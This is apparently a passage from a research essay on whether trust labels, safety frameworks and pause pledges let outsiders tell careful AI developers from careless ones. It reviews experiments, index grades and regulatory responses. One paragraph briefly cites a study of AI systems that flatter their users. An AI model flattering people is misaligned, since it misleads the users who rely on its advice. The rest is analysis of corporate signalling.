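Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a label makes people trust an AI product more. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults how far they would trust AI in an imagined high-stakes situation, such as a medical diagnosis, and an imagined low-stakes one, such as music recommendations, before and after introducing a certification label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 out of 100 when the stakes were high and from 67 to 73 when they were low. The same people gave ratings before and after, so some may have raised the later ones because they guessed what the researchers were looking for.

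In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by assigning people to groups at random. In the largest of their three experiments, 846 people, nearly all in the UK, read about fictional AI systems, such as one that screens job applications. Some learned that the first system had a label for trustworthy AI, and the others that it had none. On a seven-point scale, the label raised trust in the system's competence from 4.3 to 5.1 and intention to use it from 3.4 to 4.0.

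Everyone then rated a second system, which had no label. People who had just seen a labelled system were less willing to use the second one (3.0, compared with 3.3 for the others). A careful developer without a label could therefore lose customers when a careless competitor gets one.

Participants trusted the label even though the researchers had designed it themselves and no participant could have seen it before. In an earlier experiment with 232 people, a version that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one did, although a lax certifier could print the same list.

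Other researchers found little or no effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and to decide how much an adviser should invest for them. People whose automated adviser came with no assurance invested €51,673 on average, compared with €54,454 if TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, had certified the adviser, and €56,020 if the bank presented a mathematical proof that the adviser worked as intended. These differences were not statistically significant, and neither form of assurance increased trust.

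The certified adviser came with a statement that certification did not ensure it worked correctly. Few sellers would put such a disclaimer on a label, so real labels may have more effect. The result for the proof is more discouraging for careful developers, because a proof is much stronger evidence than a certificate of good procedures, but these participants did not reward it significantly more.

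Who issues a label may matter more than what it certifies. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, but that trust rose among people who trusted the issuer. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reviews this mixed evidence and mentions another possible explanation, which is that labels help most when people already find a system moderately trustworthy.

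Wording has a limited effect too. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI. The choice of word did not significantly change their judgements of particular driving scenarios, but those who read "trustworthy" thought the AI was more benevolent.

Most of these experiments measured opinions about imaginary products, and opinions can change without behaviour changing much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people. Warnings that an AI system flattered its users slightly reduced trust in it but had little effect on how far people followed its advice.

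There is much less evidence about professional buyers and investors. Websites kept renewing their TRUSTe seals, which suggests they expected to gain from them, but nobody has published a comparable test of AI certificates. At least one large customer has penalised a developer for what many people would regard as care. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The second premise is therefore true of some receivers and some signals, and we do not know how large the reward is.

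### Can careless developers copy the signals?

Four of the nine companies in the index have no published framework. This is some evidence against the third premise, because if a framework were very easy to copy and brought a reward, we would expect all nine to have one.

These four companies may have less to gain from a framework. Three are Chinese, and the institute notes that Chinese companies respond mainly to binding rules and official standards, so their customers and regulators may not expect a voluntary framework. The fourth, Mistral, plays down the risks of the most advanced AI, so it has little to gain from a document about them. Both explanations are compatible with frameworks being easy to copy. But the companies may also expect a framework to commit them to more than the work of writing it, for instance because critics would hold them to it.

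xAI does have a framework, and the reviewers' comments suggest that it was not expensive to adopt. They found no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing models, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. A company can publish thresholds of this kind without changing how it works.

Recent statements about pausing AI development are even easier to make. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. All of them would stop only if several well-resourced companies, in the United States, China and elsewhere, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. The companies have not defined what would start or end the pause, and none has promised to go first.

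A careful company might insist on such conditions to avoid falling behind less careful ones. But a careless company can endorse the same pause while giving up almost nothing, because it will not have to stop until the others agree.

### Can receivers tell the copies apart?

The expert reviewers distinguished among the frameworks, giving the five companies with frameworks grades ranging from B− to D. xAI's D was only slightly better than the D− that Z.ai and Alibaba got without a framework, so having a framework did little by itself to raise a company's grade.

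Signing the European Union's code of practice was also a poor guide to a company's overall grade. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral all signed the whole code, and their grades range from C+ to F. Meta refused to sign any of it and scored well above Mistral.

The experts' judgements may also partly reflect conduct. Among the five companies with frameworks, those with better framework grades also tended to have better grades for current harms, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied on current harms. We would not expect this pattern if careless developers had copied the documents perfectly.

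But the evidence is weak. It covers only five companies, and the same panel supplied both sets of grades, so a reviewer's general impression of a company could have influenced both. Some safety benchmarks also reward general ability, as Ren and colleagues found, which favours the companies with the strongest models. The similar ranking in the study by Stelling and colleagues does not independently confirm the result, because the institute used indicators and evidence from the same organisation, SaferAI.

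Experts can judge a company better when they have evidence that the company did not write. For example, Meta's whistleblower protection policy scored reasonably well on paper, but the reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it and had suppressed dissent in other cases, which the policy alone would not have shown.

No such evidence was available for much of the index. The institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also finds it hard to tell whether a company that discloses little is also doing little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report, so the institute's assumption must sometimes be wrong.

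The public has far less information. When Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Swiss label, only two understood "fair user interaction", one of its four criteria, as the certifier did. Some worried that a label could lead to "blind trust" if it did not cover the AI's accuracy.

A good index can pass on some of the experts' knowledge. The Future of Life Institute wants to help the public distinguish "genuine safety measures from empty commitments", and a grade that varies between companies does this better than a badge they all have. But the overall grade leaves out a great deal. For example, Anthropic got a C+ overall and OpenAI a C, though both got a D+ for existential safety.

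The fourth premise is therefore too strong for experts, who can partly tell careful developers from careless ones and so seem to face only partial pooling. It is closer to the truth for people who see only a label or a headline, and much of the public may face nearly complete pooling.

### Does pooling harm anyone?

The model predicts that careful developers will lose the reward for being careful and become less careful, and some recent events fit this prediction. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and Stanford HAI reports that leading developers are disclosing less.

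Other explanations fit just as well. A developer might abandon a promise to pause because it feared losing the technical lead, even if customers could tell it was careful, and some of the four did cite their competitors. Developers may also disclose less to protect trade secrets. We could blame pooling only if we had evidence that companies retreated because outsiders had stopped giving them credit for care, and nobody has produced it.

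The evidence that regulators relax is mixed. American officials welcomed privately run privacy seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive rules, and the 2026 White House accord left companies to police themselves. But California and New York have turned voluntary frameworks into legal requirements, and Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits. The companies' frameworks gave legislators something definite to require. Axios is more pessimistic, concluding from the index that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. Nobody knows whether stricter laws would have come sooner if companies had promised less.

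Distrust can spread from one company to another in other markets. In experiments published in 2007, Peter Darke and Robin Ritchie found that people misled by one advertisement became more suspicious of later ones, even from unrelated companies. In AI, one of the index's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If so, a careful company that later makes a sincere promise will get less credit for it. But that is one expert's opinion, and no experiment has tested whether one AI developer's broken safety promise makes people distrust the others.

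### Empty promises that become real

Pooling may also do some good. In a 2013 article on corporate social responsibility, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defended what they called *aspirational talk*, in which a company announces ideals it does not yet meet. Employees can quote the ideal when they ask for staff or money, and critics can use it to embarrass managers, who may then find it easier to improve than to explain the gap. On this view, companies would stop announcing ambitious ideals if outsiders insisted that they claim only what they already do.

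Copying a framework might make a careless AI developer more careful. The developer has to assign someone to run the tests it described, and that person may start to object when managers skip them. Critics already cite companies' own statements against them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the company's own policies, and the index's reviewers want outsiders to hold developers to the thresholds they have published. Responsible Care is an encouraging precedent because membership may have reduced accidents, even though it was a poor indicator of whether a company was clean.

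The process can fail if critics cannot see the gap between a company's words and its conduct, as when the company keeps its test results private. It can also fail if the company closes the gap by lowering the ideal, as the four developers did with their promises to pause. Aspirational talk therefore deserves more credit when a company's promises concern things outsiders can see and the company cannot quietly withdraw them.

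Even where aspirational talk works, it does not help customers choose between developers.

### When accusations lead to silence

Accusing companies of safety-washing may discourage honest ones from speaking. Environmental campaigners call it *greenhushing* when companies keep quiet about their environmental goals. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies and reported that nearly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them. Fear of greenwashing accusations is one plausible reason, though the survey does not establish it. In a 2011 model, Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell showed that when activists punish companies for publicising only their good news, some companies may publish nothing.

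Accusations do not always have this effect, as the worked example shows. When copying costs 25, 60% of careless developers publish a framework and a careful developer gets 55. Now suppose accusations cost every publisher 10 on average, whether or not it deserves them. Copying then costs 35, so only about 31% of careless developers publish, and receivers' belief that a publisher is careful rises from 0.42 to 0.58. The careful developer gains 10 from this extra trust, which offsets the accusations, so it still gets 55.

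The careful developer does lose if critics accuse it more often than they accuse its careless competitors. If accusations lower the payoff from publishing by an average of 20 for careful developers and 2 for careless ones, a careful developer would get only 37 by publishing. It would stop publishing, because it could get 40 by staying silent.

Critics can easily make this mistake, because a company that publishes more gives them more to criticise. OpenAI was the only company in the index to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It revealed that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute told it to assess such risks earlier. The advice was reasonable, but companies that disclosed nothing avoided that criticism.

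The index reduces the advantage of silence by giving low grades to companies that publish little. A critic who writes about one bad clause in a long framework could do something similar by also naming the companies that have no such clause. Some silent companies may take more care than they disclose, and this would be unfair to them, but it would give them a reason to disclose more.

### Why pooling is hard to observe

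All these arguments lack an agreed measure of how careful developers are. Edelman could compare websites' seals with independent tests of the sites, but AI researchers have only substitutes, each with a serious flaw. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't look, so a long list of incidents may be a sign of care. Benchmarks measure the model, often its general ability, rather than the developer's care. Expert grades are based partly on the companies' documents, so using them to test whether the documents are informative would be circular.

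People can therefore agree on every grade in the index and still disagree about pooling. One reader may conclude that the spread from B− to D reflects real differences in care, which anyone can see by reading the frameworks closely. Another may think it mostly reflects how well the companies write and how cautious their lawyers are. A third may think all nine companies are careless about the largest risks, which leaves no careful developers for the others to copy.

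To decide between them, researchers would need information from inside several companies. An auditor could record what share of planned launches each company delayed or changed after a bad test result, and how serious those results were. Researchers could then check whether companies with better frameworks acted on bad results more often.
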